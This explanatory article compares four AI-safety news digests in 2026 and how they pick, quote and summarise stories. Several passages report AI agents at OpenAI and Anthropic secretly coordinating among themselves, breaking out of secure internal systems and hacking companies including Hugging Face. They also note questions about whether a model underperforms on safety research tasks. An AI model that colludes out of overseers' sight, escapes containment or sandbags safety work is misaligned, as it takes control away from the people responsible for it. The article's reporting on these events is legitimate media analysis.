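# AI news digest newsletters for readers concerned with AI safety

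## What these newsletters are and who writes them

A digest newsletter is a regular email and web publication that selects and summarizes recent developments from many sources. Several digests about artificial intelligence (AI) serve safety-minded readers, who think advanced AI may cause large-scale harm and follow the news with that in mind. The four main ones are Import AI, by Jack Clark; the weekly AI posts on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase; Transformer, edited by Shakeel Hashim; and the AI Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. All four were active in late November and early December 2026.

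*The strongest AI bills yet*, the 4 December issue of Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), led with two new bills in the US Congress. It then covered the hearings at which lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It also reported a call from the National Security Agency for immediate upgrades to cryptography, and a White House deadline for AI developers to hire outside safety auditors. A reader could have found all of this on news sites, but as separate stories spread over several days and mixed with other news. A digest gives readers a finite list, because its editors have already decided which of the week's events deserve attention and in what order.

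A research paper differs in another way, because it gives one result at full length, from the people who obtained it. In *Import AI 482*, from November 2026, Clark spends a few paragraphs on a test by researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory of whether AI agents that run experiments report how uncertain their measurements are. He explains the set-up, names the models that did well and links to the paper. Under the label "Why this matters", he then gives his own view of what the result means for AI doing science. He took no part in the research, and the researchers might weigh the result differently. Most of a digest is second-hand in this sense, which is the main reason to ask how its writer works.

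Finally, an essay makes one argument from beginning to end, while the items in a digest can be unrelated. Any argument in a digest builds up over months, through the kinds of items the writer keeps choosing and the points the writer keeps making about them.

A digest is safety-minded because of the outlook of the people who put it together. Transformer says there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to AI that would radically reshape it, and a chance that such technology could pose risks to society as a whole. It covers AI "through that lens", but doesn't claim to know how likely this is or how soon it might come. Mowshowitz lists catastrophic and existential risk among his regular subjects.

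Import AI fits the description less neatly, since Clark presents it as a newsletter about research and doesn't mention danger in his statement of purpose. His concern with safety shows in how he interprets the research. In *Import AI 480*, he reports on a glove from Meta that records the pressure and position of a wearer's fingers, which helps engineers teach robots to handle objects. Another newsletter would treat this as a robotics story, but Clark imagines an AI system that has escaped human control and pays people to wear such gloves so that it can act in the physical world and collect data from it. He adds that he has begun to find it helpful to read papers while asking "how would an AI use this". Safety-minded digests differ from general AI newsletters at least as much in their framing, meaning what they stress and how they interpret it, as in their choice of news.

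### The four main newsletters

Import AI is the oldest. Clark started it in 2016, the year he left journalism for OpenAI. He had covered distributed systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, and he later co-founded Anthropic. On the newsletter's "about" page, he writes that the greatest challenge of the century is making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He thinks instability comes partly from a few people knowing what is happening while most do not, and that closing this gap will help society stay steady through great change. He doesn't name a profession as his audience, but the items assume a reader who can follow a description of a benchmark. Each regular issue ends with a short science-fiction story. The story in issue 482 is set in 2033, when machines are allowed to use their own inventions only after human experts have understood and explained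 them.

Clark acknowledges that his position is unusual for someone who reports on an industry. *Import AI 477*, from October 2026, is a speech he gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He argued that the "singularity", a period of AI-driven progress too fast for people to keep up with, had begun. In his introduction, he calls himself a narrator of AI developments, one of the people causing them, and a translator between communities, and says he wants to be clear about "my own culpability".

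Clark also calls Import AI a weekly newsletter. In late 2026 he was publishing one issue a week, going from *Import AI 476* on 12 October to issue 482 by 24 November. He does take some weeks off, and published 45 issues in the 53 weeks between *Import AI 423* on 4 August 2025 and *Import AI 468* on 10 August 2026.

Mowshowitz, a New York writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, keeps a stricter schedule. His numbered AI posts normally come out on Thursdays. He published *AI #165* on 23 April 2026 and *AI #197* on 3 December, 32 weeks later, so he missed no week in between, despite a vacation in November. According to his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, he usually publishes five posts a week, and its archive shows that he posted every weekday from 9 to 24 April 2026. Of those twelve posts, two were numbered AI posts and six covered two new Anthropic models,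 Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, in three parts each.

When a subject grows too large for the weekly digest, Mowshowitz covers it in a separate post and links to that post in the next digest's introduction. The introduction to *AI #197*, for example, links to posts on a new OpenAI model and on OpenAI's plans for outside evaluators, among others. Someone who reads only the digest learns of these subjects and what Mowshowitz concluded, but has to click through for the reasons.

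Mowshowitz sorts the items in his weekly post into recurring sections. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" covers everyday uses of AI, "They Took Our Jobs" covers employment, and "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakes and bots. Uses and ordinary harms come before catastrophic risk. He hopes readers will stay for the later part, which he considers important, but encourages everyone to read whichever parts they find most valuable. He writes for anyone interested, and also covers housing, medicine, education and games. He avoids heavily political topics where he can.

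He describes his purpose as both "long term world model building", meaning working out over time how things fit together, and short-term updates with a "speed premium", the added value of covering something soon after it happens. In *AI #196*, the 2026 Thanksgiving issue, he thanked his readers for trusting him to "curate and bring this information" to them.

Of the four newsletters, Transformer has changed the most since it began. Hashim, a former journalist at The Economist, spent about a year sending a private weekly summary to several hundred people who worked on AI in government, universities and nonprofits. In 2024 he opened it to everyone. Its launch post names policymakers and people interested in AI policy as the intended readers, a more specific description than the other three newsletters give. Hashim wrote that he started it because he had yet to find an AI newsletter "as comprehensive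 and quick as I'd like".

For its first year, Transformer was mostly one person's weekly letter. In September 2025, Hashim announced "Transformer 2.0", a team of reporters and editors covering "the power and politics of AI". Transformer gained a managing editor, a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area and a section for outside opinion, and Hashim promised to keep the weekly briefing. By default, subscribers would get the briefing and a selection of the newsroom's own stories in two emails a week, or three in a busy week. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports reporting on AI, publishes Transformer.

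The relaunch changed the digest too. Three people signed the issue of 4 December 2026. It opens with three one-sentence items under "Need to know", makes most of its argument in "The big story", and then lists seven pieces from the newsroom's own series on the 2028 US presidential election under "This week on Transformer". So the briefing now both sums up what other people have published and done and leads readers to Transformer's own journalism. A reader can judge how widely its editors have looked by counting the outside sources separately.

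The AI Safety Newsletter is the only one of the four from an organisation whose main work isn't publishing. The Center for AI Safety, which does research and campaigns on the risks of AI, began the newsletter in 2023. Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, have signed every recent issue, sometimes with Alice Blair. The standard greeting describes the newsletter as covering developments in AI and AI safety with "No technical background required", which makes it the one most plainly meant for newcomers.

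It is also the least frequent. From 21 July to 24 November 2026, the center published an issue every second Tuesday. The last of these, #86, covered accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Earlier issues were less evenly spaced, with 19 days between #75 and #76. A typical headline names one main story, and a line beneath it adds one or two more. Issue #85, for example, paired the results of the US midterm elections with a dispute among safety advocates over strategy.

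These four newsletters are poor substitutes for one another. Clark mostly covers research, and his newsletter includes items Transformer may never cover, such as a benchmark for Huawei chips. Hashim's team at Transformer follows Congress and the White House closely. Mowshowitz tries to cover nearly everything, in a strong personal voice, while the Center for AI Safety picks a few stories every two weeks for readers with little time. When two of them agree on what mattered in a given week, that is some evidence that it did, because their writers set out to look in different places. It is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected observers would be, since all of them start from similar worries about where AI is heading.

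### Where the form came from

Import AI had a loose format at first. In issues 7 to 10, from the autumn of 2016, Clark wrote short paragraphs, each with a joking label in front and links inside. He mixed papers with company news, free lectures, job advertisements and requests for tips. The regular "Why this matters" had not yet appeared. Issue 8 already covered the problem that digests exist to solve, with an item on the "deluge" of deep-learning papers and two new tools for sorting through them. Clark was also already interested in misuse. When DeepMind showed that a neural network could generate realistic speech, he remarked in issue 7 that propagandists might one day fake a recording of Barack Obama.

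The closest forerunner of the safety-minded digest was the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley and ran until 2022. Shah summarised new papers and blog posts on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote for researchers in that field, a much smaller audience than any of today's four newsletters has. His lasting contribution was to put his own assessment after each summary under a separate label, "Rohin's opinion", so that readers could use the summary without relying on his view.

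Mowshowitz came to AI from writing about the Covid-19 pandemic. Starting in 2020, he wrote weekly posts in which he went through the latest figures, studies and official statements and argued with them at length. He began covering AI the same way in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made the subject widely known. The numbering of his AI posts fits that date, since counting back one issue a week from #197 gives about the beginning of March 2023. Like the Covid posts, the AI posts have long quotations with replies and recurring headings, and he still prefers to give a view now and correct it later.

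Two related newsletters only partly fit this category. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes a monthly newsletter that mixes policy news with its own reports, contests and podcasts, as in *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). The ML Safety Newsletter, which Hendrycks founded in 2021, summarises technical papers for machine-learning researchers.

### The work of putting one together

Single bloggers and newsrooms have to do the same jobs for each issue. They gather news from papers, social media, hearings and company announcements, and leave most of it out. They summarize what remains, usually with some quotation and often with comment, and readers should be able to tell these apart. They also decide how long the issue may be and how to help readers find their way through it. Facts need checking before publication and sometimes correcting afterwards, and readers need to know who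 employs the writer and who pays. AI systems can now do some of this work, so each writer must decide how much to give them. All these choices depend on the readers, so the writer also has to find out who subscribes and whether they get AI news from anyone else.

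## Gathering the news and choosing what goes in

The differences between the four newsletters begin with how their writers find and choose items.

### Mowshowitz sorts a whole week

Mowshowitz works from written sources rather than interviews. In *AI #194* (2026), he drew on a New York Times article, a post on X and a report from METR, an organization that tests AI models. When a company releases a model, he starts with the model card, the company's description of the model's abilities, tests and risks. Podcasts and recorded talks have their own heading, "The Week in Audio". Reading is quicker than arranging interviews, which helps one person cover a whole week, but he can't include a story until somebody else has written about it.

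He then sorts what he has found under headings. *AI #194* has 35, many of which return from week to week, such as "Chip City" for computer chips and "The Quest for Sane Regulations" for AI law. He adds others as needed, such as "OpenAI's Control Room". The returning headings probably influence what he looks for. "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" comes straight after the section on everyday uses of AI, so each week he has a reason to look for cases where AI was no help. Returning headings also make room for items too minor to be a main story.

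In the 12 November issue, Mowshowitz named three big stories he had already covered in separate posts: Anthropic's release of its model Claude Fable 5.2, reports about the personal conduct of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and METR's report on how quickly AI research is speeding up. He gave each a short section beginning "Briefly on", where he added what had happened since. For the Huang story, that was another press report and the news that Nvidia's board was looking for an interim chief executive.

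When a matter is still unclear, Mowshowitz gives a short, provisional view and promises a longer one, which lets him publish quickly while remaining cautious. He read the documentation for Fable 5.2 within days of its release, but said his full report would come "once we all have more time with it". He treated forecasts the same way. After METR's report, many people estimated that AI might transform the world much sooner than they had thought. He wrote that there was a real risk of this happening in 2027 and that some people had revised their estimates too far, and he left the full discussion for later.

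The headings of *AI #194* also show how he applies his rule of avoiding heavily political topics. Regulation, antitrust law and President Trump's openness to AI "guardrails" have sections because they directly concern AI, but there is no section on the US midterm elections, held nine days earlier. Keeping out of party politics is practical for a writer who covers AI for everyone, since readers who dislike his view of a party might stop reading him on AI. But elections decide who writes AI laws, so readers who want to follow that need another source.

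### Clark picks a few papers

Clark says Import AI relies on research preprints and reader feedback. A typical issue covers a few papers from very different fields. Clark opened issue 476, from 12 October 2026, with a new benchmark, or standard test, of whether AI models can work out what a picture implies but doesn't show. One question asks whether a bookcase in a photograph has room for more books. People scored 93.1% and the best model 53.6%. The other subjects in the issue's title were creativity and self-improving AI, open-weight models (which anyone can download) that lag behind China's, and AI in space.

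He also chooses non-technical work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, led with a paper by the research institute RAND on how the United States should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The issue's title also listed a human brain in a mouse skull and "machine hermeneutics". Each of these could indicate where AI, or science done with it, is heading. Some choices also continue a theme from earlier issues. In his introduction to issue 477, Clark told readers they had seen him follow one "megatrend" all year, in which AI begins to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own.

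Because Clark writes about research, he can leave reporting the news to others. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI secretly set up a way to communicate, acted together and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) assumed that "we've all heard about" the incident and summarized it in a sentence. The rest of the item covers the two features that frightened him most, how the agents communicated and how selflessly they behaved. This suits readers who already know the story, but someone with no other source of AI news would get Clark's interpretation of an event before learning much about what happened.

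### Transformer moves from listing to ranking

Transformer's early issues came close to the comprehensive briefing that Hashim had wanted to read. The issue of 8 November 2024, days after the US presidential election, gave most items about one sentence each. It named the favourites for commerce secretary, reported that Senator Chuck Schumer's framework for AI law was "likely dead" and that Ted Cruz would probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and noted Anthropic's decision not to congratulate Donald Trump when other companies' leaders did. An editor can include a one-sentence item without first deciding how much it matters, but readers then have to judge that for themselves.

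By 2026 the digest, now called Transformer Weekly, was doing much more of that work through its three "Need to know" items and its "big story". In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) made super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections, the big story. The three items above it were the first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on the risks of AI; a lawsuit by eight state attorneys general against OpenAI; and the discovery of an alleged spy at OpenAI. All four stories concern governments, courts, elections or national security.

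These choices fit the readers Transformer wants. In an April 2026 job notice for a head of audience, it described its purpose as giving decision makers what they need to "anticipate and steer" the effects of transformative AI. The person hired would also influence what gets covered, by running experiments on what reaches readers, turning the results into "concrete editorial and distribution decisions" and having a say in new areas of coverage. Such experiments can help a newsroom notice that it is explaining an important subject badly, but they can also tempt editors to drop important subjects that few people click on.

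Unlike Mowshowitz, Transformer's staff can find and report stories that nobody has written. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff the independent bodies that many lawmakers want to inspect AI companies.

### The Center for AI Safety chooses a few stories

The AI Safety Newsletter has room for the fewest stories. The Center for AI Safety named 29 stories in the titles and subtitles of the newsletter's twelve issues from 17 June to 24 November 2026, with no more than three in any issue. Mowshowitz's 12 November issue alone had more than 29 headings.

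Four of the twelve AISN issues led with cyberattacks or with AI systems escaping control. Three led with new models or government limits on them, three with elections or agreements involving governments, and two with disputes over Anthropic's conduct. None led with a single research paper, the kind of item that fills Import AI. Research appears lower down. In *AISN #76* (2026), Hiscott and Hendrycks covered two benchmarks that suggested rapid progress in AI, but placed them below two other stories: the return of Anthropic's Fable 5 after the US government lifted its restrictions, and new government limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

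With so few stories, the editors can follow one from issue to issue. Issue #75 led with the government's restrictions on Fable, so regular readers of #76 learned how that story ended. The wait between issues also gives the editors time to see which stories last, but news from the day after an issue is two weeks old when the next one comes out.

### The week of 5 to 13 November 2026

The second week of November 2026 was busy for AI news. METR published its report on 5 November, two days after the midterms, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The table compares the main stories in Mowshowitz's digest and the AI Safety Newsletter with two separate articles from Transformer. The articles are Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published on 4 November, the morning after the vote, and Irwin's report on auditors. A dash means the story wasn't a main one, although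 a shorter item may have mentioned it.

| Story | Mowshowitz, 12 November | AI Safety Newsletter, 10 November | Transformer articles, 4 and 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Fable 5.2 | Lead | – | – |
| Reports about Nvidia's head | Main story | – | – |
| METR's report on AI research | Main story | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra's poor results on safety research tasks | One line in the introduction | – | – |
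| US midterm elections | – | Lead | Hashim |
| Dispute over safety strategy | – | Second story | – |
| Shortage of AI auditors | – | – | Irwin |

Of the seven stories, only the one on the midterms appears in two of the three columns. The other six appear in one each. Going by his weekly numbering, Clark's issue for these days was *Import AI 480*. Its item on Meta's glove for recording hand movements matches none of the stories in the table.

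Some of these differences come from publication dates. The AI Safety Newsletter came out one day after the release of Fable 5.2 and one day before Mowshowitz's first post about Huang. The midterms were no longer news when Mowshowitz's issue came out, and he had already published another digest since the vote.

The AI Safety Newsletter left METR's report out of the titles and subtitles of two issues, and timing doesn't explain the omission. The report was five days old when Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, gave their two headline places to the midterms and the dispute over whether to persuade companies to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay ahead. Two weeks later, the subtitle of #86 mentioned Huang's return to Nvidia but not the report. Mowshowitz, by contrast, gave the report a section, in which he wrote that there was a real chance of superintelligence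 within a year.

The two publications that covered the midterms chose similar facts and treated them with equal care. Hashim wrote that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He still expected the result to matter for AI, because a Democratic Congress was much more likely to pass strong AI laws. He also counted more than 30 successful ballot measures to restrict data centers. Hiscott and Hendrycks put data centers in their headline too. They reported a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but added that more people had named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living.

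### How often the newsletters choose the same story

One week could be unusual, so it helps to compare several. Transformer Weekly, Import AI and the AI Safety Newsletter came out within a few days of one another four times between late August and late October 2026. Transformer's main stories in this period varied widely. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) discussed the public anger that job losses might cause. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) used polls to argue that the president's opposition to regulation would hurt him. *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covered a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The next table lists the stories that each newsletter put in its title, subtitle or opening items.

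| Dates | Transformer Weekly | Import AI | AI Safety Newsletter | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August to 1 September | Jackson and colleagues: jobs; Anthropic's share sale; a stalled executive order; Hugging Face | Clark: Hugging Face; space mining; the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on AI | #80: attacks on critical infrastructure; Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by all three |
| 15 to 21 September | Hashim and colleagues: Trump's stance; a hack of OpenAI; US–China talks; AI-led research at Anthropic | Clark: RAND's strategy; a human brain in a mouse skull; machine hermeneutics | #81: an Anthropic researcher's resignation; GPT-6 Astra | None |
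| 12 to 16 October | Hashim and Irwin: super PACs; the Super Intelligence Force; a lawsuit against OpenAI; an alleged spy | Clark: a visual benchmark; creativity and self-improvement; open-weight models; AI in space | #83: a White House accord; the Team Human campaign; a course on AI safety | None |
| 19 to 27 October | Hashim and colleagues: the PHP flaw; Anthropic's leaked bill; changes to a California AI law; Anthropic's share sale | Clark: his speech to the International Monetary Fund | #84: AI and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, by two |

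The three newsletters covered 32 stories, counting each story once per period. One story appeared in all three newsletters, another appeared in two, and the remaining 30 appeared in only one. The story counted as shared by two newsletters matches only loosely, since one covered a single software flaw and the other a broader story about hacking.

Over a longer period, the newsletters overlap more than this. Transformer listed the US–China talks on 18 September, and they were the AI Safety Newsletter's main story on 29 September. Anthropic's share sale was among Transformer's opening items in August and October, and was in the title of the AI Safety Newsletter on 24 November. The AI Safety Newsletter, which is fortnightly, often covers a story after the weekly Transformer does. Still, someone who reads only one of these newsletters misses most of what the other editors considered important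 in a given week.

### What fifty issues of Import AI covered

Both of the shared stories involved hacking, which is also the subject Clark has returned to most often. In Jacob's Research Journal's *The Mind at the Frontier*, a blogger read 50 issues of Import AI, from #403 on 10 March 2025 to #452 on 6 April 2026, and counted the issues in which each of 15 themes appeared. The four most relevant results were:

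| Theme | Issues out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and other uses of AI for both attack and defence | 24 |
| Chinese AI | 15 |
| Decentralized training, in which many separate computers train one model | 15 |
| AI that automates AI research | 14 |

This is one person's count, and parts of it are inconsistent. The blogger describes 24 issues out of 50 as "nearly every week", but that is about every second issue. He also says that Clark followed Chinese computing independence through 15 issues after #417. Counting #417, that makes at least 16 issues on Chinese AI, one more than his total.

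He gives no rule for deciding when an issue covers a theme, and the choice of rule can change the result. For example, Clark mentioned in issue 476 that two Chinese models did poorly on the visual benchmark, scoring 26.8% and 25.5%. A reader might count that as coverage of Chinese AI, or might count only items mainly about China. A passing mention also counts the same as a long item, so the figures don't measure how much space Clark gave each theme.

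The broad pattern is still believable because it continues in later issues. Clark led issue 471 with the Hugging Face hack, and the title of issue 476 included self-improving AI and a comparison with Chinese models. Import AI readers can expect to read about hacking often, and about China and the automation of AI research fairly regularly. Readers who want steady coverage of elections or lawsuits will need another source.

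Jacob's Research Journal also suggests that cybersecurity may be the most discussed subject because it has the cleanest data, rather than because it matters most. Clark could report, for example, that the average number of steps an AI system completed in a test attack rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026. A result like this is easy to explain and update, which makes it attractive to anyone choosing items under time pressure. A gradual loss of human control over decisions, for instance, would be much harder to report this way.

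### How selection goes wrong

A prominent story can draw attention away from a more important one. In Transformer's 28 August issue, Jackson and colleagues made jobs and public anger the main story and put the finding that OpenAI's agents had acted as a "collective" last among the three opening items. Three days later, Clark wrote that the same finding had made him worry much more about humans losing a conflict with machines. Either choice is defensible, since jobs affect far more people directly. But someone who read only Transformer could easily have thought the finding was a minor development in an old story.

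Scandals are especially likely to crowd out other news because they produce new revelations every day, each of which is another item. Writers who work from published sources are exposed to this because reporters' interest in a scandal fills their reading. In *AI #194*, the reports about Huang were one of the three big stories. The finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks got a single sentence in the introduction, although it bears directly on whether AI can help make AI safe. Mowshowitz limited the damage by giving both subjects separate posts, and he had a later section on whether Astra is misaligned. A newsletter with room for only two or three stories can't do this, because each story it accepts pushes another out.

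Slow developments are easy to miss because no single week brings an event to report. Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development work led by its AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Hashim and colleagues reported the figure in September, after Anthropic published it, as their third opening item. The wider subject became one of Mowshowitz's big stories only in November, when METR's report gave people something new to react to.

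Hashim (2025) described this problem a year earlier in *The unseen acceleration*. He called 2025 "arguably the muddiest year of AI discourse yet" and wrote that the gap between what was happening and what got the most attention was larger than ever. He thought this was partly because tests of automated AI research and of biological risk are hard to grasp. An editor can compensate by reporting the same few measurements at regular intervals, whether or not they have made news, as Clark has in effect done with cyberattacks. Someone has to ask people about developments that nobody measures, as Irwin did about the shortage of auditors.

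A writer's absence can also leave a gap in coverage, as in the weeks Clark takes off from Import AI. His speech in Bangkok left a similar gap because it filled a whole issue that would otherwise have covered that week's research. A missed week probably harms Import AI less than it would a news digest, because a good paper is still worth describing a month later, while news about a bill or a hearing may be useless by then.

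Transformer's larger staff helps it publish when someone is away. Hashim usually signs the Weekly, but Jackson and colleagues produced the 28 August issue without him, and Hashim and Irwin produced the 16 October issue without Ford. The staff still take holidays together, and at the end of 2025 Hashim told readers that the Weekly would return on 9 January, with only some "fun holiday pieces" in between.

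## Summarising, quoting and commenting on an item

After choosing a story, the writer condenses a paper, post or press report into a few sentences or paragraphs. The four newsletters do this differently, and some of their methods make it easier to distinguish the source's findings from the writer's opinion of them.

### Mowshowitz quotes and answers

Much of Mowshowitz's digest consists of quotations. He indents each one, names the speaker, links to the original and adds his own comment before or after it. The comment can be very short. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) used only the word "Whoops" to introduce a complaint that users of Elon Musk's Grok Bot were running out of their weekly allowance. He followed it with Musk's answer that the service had cost far too much to run relative to its revenue.

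Sometimes he makes his point through the order of the quotations, without commenting. In the same issue, he asked why some companies still don't use AI. He then quoted Ryan Petersen, the head of the logistics company Flexport, who had heard from a large European firm that German workers' councils prevented it. Next he quoted two commentators who both said that adoption was still at a very early stage. He didn't quote anyone from the firm or a workers' council, so readers have only Petersen's account of the reason.

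Unlike paraphrase, quoting at length lets readers see the words Mowshowitz is answering and judge whether his answer misses the point. This only works if the quotations are faithful, and he edits them more freely than a newspaper would. On the "about" page of Don't Worry About the Vase, he says he corrects obvious typos and capitalization, cuts for length, adds or removes paragraph breaks and turns prose into numbered lists. An ellipsis marks a gap, and square brackets sometimes mark a paraphrase that supplies missing context. He tries to keep all the relevant context, but says his changes will "typically be unmarked" and advises readers to check the original where it matters.

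Most of these edits are harmless, but layout can change how an argument comes across. Loose remarks look more like a worked-out case when he numbers them, and readers can't tell who added the numbers. Anyone reusing a quotation from his digest should copy it from the original.

### Clark explains, comments and tells a story

Clark uses the label "Why this matters" to mark where his summary of a paper ends and his opinion begins. He covers very different material this way. According to the aggregator daily.dev, issue 448 includes one researcher's new forecasts of AI progress, 14 proposed measures of how far AI is automating AI research, a traffic surveillance system for an Indian city, a small model that monitors sea ice from a satellite, and a ByteDance system that writes code for graphics chips. The issue ends with a short story set in a future of drone warfare.

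Some issues are commentary throughout. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) reviewed the public evidence that AI companies are on the way to automating their own research. He put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He called this a "reluctant view" and said the implications made him feel "dwarfed". These remarks show only how seriously he takes the forecast, but readers will be able to judge later whether he was right because he specified an outcome, a probability and a date.

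The stories are also commentary, and not all of them are warnings. In *Import AI 458*, Clark followed an essay based on a lecture at Oxford with a story about how a "singularity" might go well. Fiction lets him show what a technical trend could mean for someone living through it, which a benchmark score can't do, and no reader will mistake it for a report. But a story doesn't need evidence, and a vivid scene can make a future seem more likely than the research in the same issue suggests.

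### Transformer puts facts before argument

Transformer's editors separate fact from opinion mainly by section, keeping the "Need to know" bullets plain and saving most of their judgments for "The big story". In the issue of 18 September 2026, Hashim and colleagues wrote in a bullet that Anthropic "said" AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. Readers can see from the attribution and the quotation marks around "leads" that this is the company's own description. In the big story, a few lines later, they called President Trump's position on AI "terrible policy".

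Writers can also use the big story to argue for a policy based on research. In March 2026, Hashim, in *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, mentioned a paper from GovAI, an AI governance research institute, that proposed ways to measure the automation of AI research, and he said governments should support such efforts. Clark's issue 448, from around the same time, covered what seems to be the same paper as one research item among several. Clark's readers are probably more interested in what the measures are than in a call for policymakers to act on them.

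Hashim signed that big story at the end, so it is clear whose opinion it is. The September big story is less clear because it uses "I" in an issue that three people signed. Readers can tell that "I" is Hashim only because the writer mentions his own article in The Guardian.

### The AI Safety Newsletter starts from the beginning

The *AI Safety Newsletter* publishes short explanatory reports for readers who may have missed earlier news. In August 2026, new facts came out about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) first reminded readers that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal systems and hacked into companies, then gave the new details. Clark, writing about the same incident, had assumed that his readers knew this background.

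Hiscott and Hendrycks often begin a paragraph with a bold sentence that states the point, and then give the evidence. In their report on the midterms, they used the bold sentence to caution that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional elections. Putting the caveat in bold is good practice because someone who skims the bold text still sees it.

The calm tone can make judgments harder to spot. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that a public statement against Anthropic "highlighted Anthropic's risk-taking", and they introduced its charges with "points out". Using "points out" treats the charges as true, while "argues" would leave the question open. Readers have a particular reason to notice the verb here because the Center for AI Safety led the statement, as the item discloses.

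### METR's report in three accounts

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of these methods because its main finding fits into one sentence only if the caveats are left out. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

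The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. By that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted that other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the remaining evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

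The limit to well-specified tasks matters because AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. On 20 November, two weeks after the report, METR released results on work that requires more judgment. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The rate of progress could therefore double on checkable tasks without doubling for the skills needed to choose a research direction.

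Three accounts of the report came out within four days of its publication. The news agency AP (2026) summarised it in one sentence. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) made it the first "Need to know" item in Transformer Weekly, in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, and called it "an alarming RSI report" in the subtitle. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Mowshowitz (2026) devoted a post to the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which begins with a summary and a numbered list of conclusions.

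| | METR | AP's summary sentence | Transformer's bullet and subtitle | Mowshowitz's summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main finding | About twice the earlier rate | Around twice as quick as a year ago | Pace has doubled in the past year | Roughly twice the earlier rate |
| Limit to well-specified tasks | Stated | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Uncertainty | 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising | Dropped | Only the word "estimates" | Range kept, as a "CI" |
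| Part played by AI | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Dropped | "in large part" | "a majority", "probably" |
| Redactions | Stated | Dropped | Dropped | Stated |
| Verdict added | – | – | "alarming" | "It doesn't look good" |

AP and Irwin and colleagues could have kept the most important caveat by adding three words, "on well-specified tasks". Transformer's bullet is the better of the two short versions, because it gives the cause and presents the doubling as an estimate. The subtitle gives readers a reaction to the report before they know what METR found. "Alarming" is a fair description of the pace of progress, but readers could also take it to mean that Anthropic's existing models were dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's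 July models were low.

Mowshowitz kept far more of the report than the others did, but he also changed more. He wrote the range as "CI ~1.3x-3x", where CI stands for confidence interval, a range normally calculated statistically. METR did calculate a confidence interval, but 1.3 and 3 were figures its staff said wouldn't surprise them. Forecasters do use the term loosely for a personal range, but other readers could mistake the staff's judgment for a calculated result.

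He added more of his own interpretation when he discussed the redactions. He thought METR was implying that the evidence it couldn't publish made a "stronger case". He had some grounds for this, since Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions. But METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it, so it may be stronger than the public evidence or just harder to interpret.

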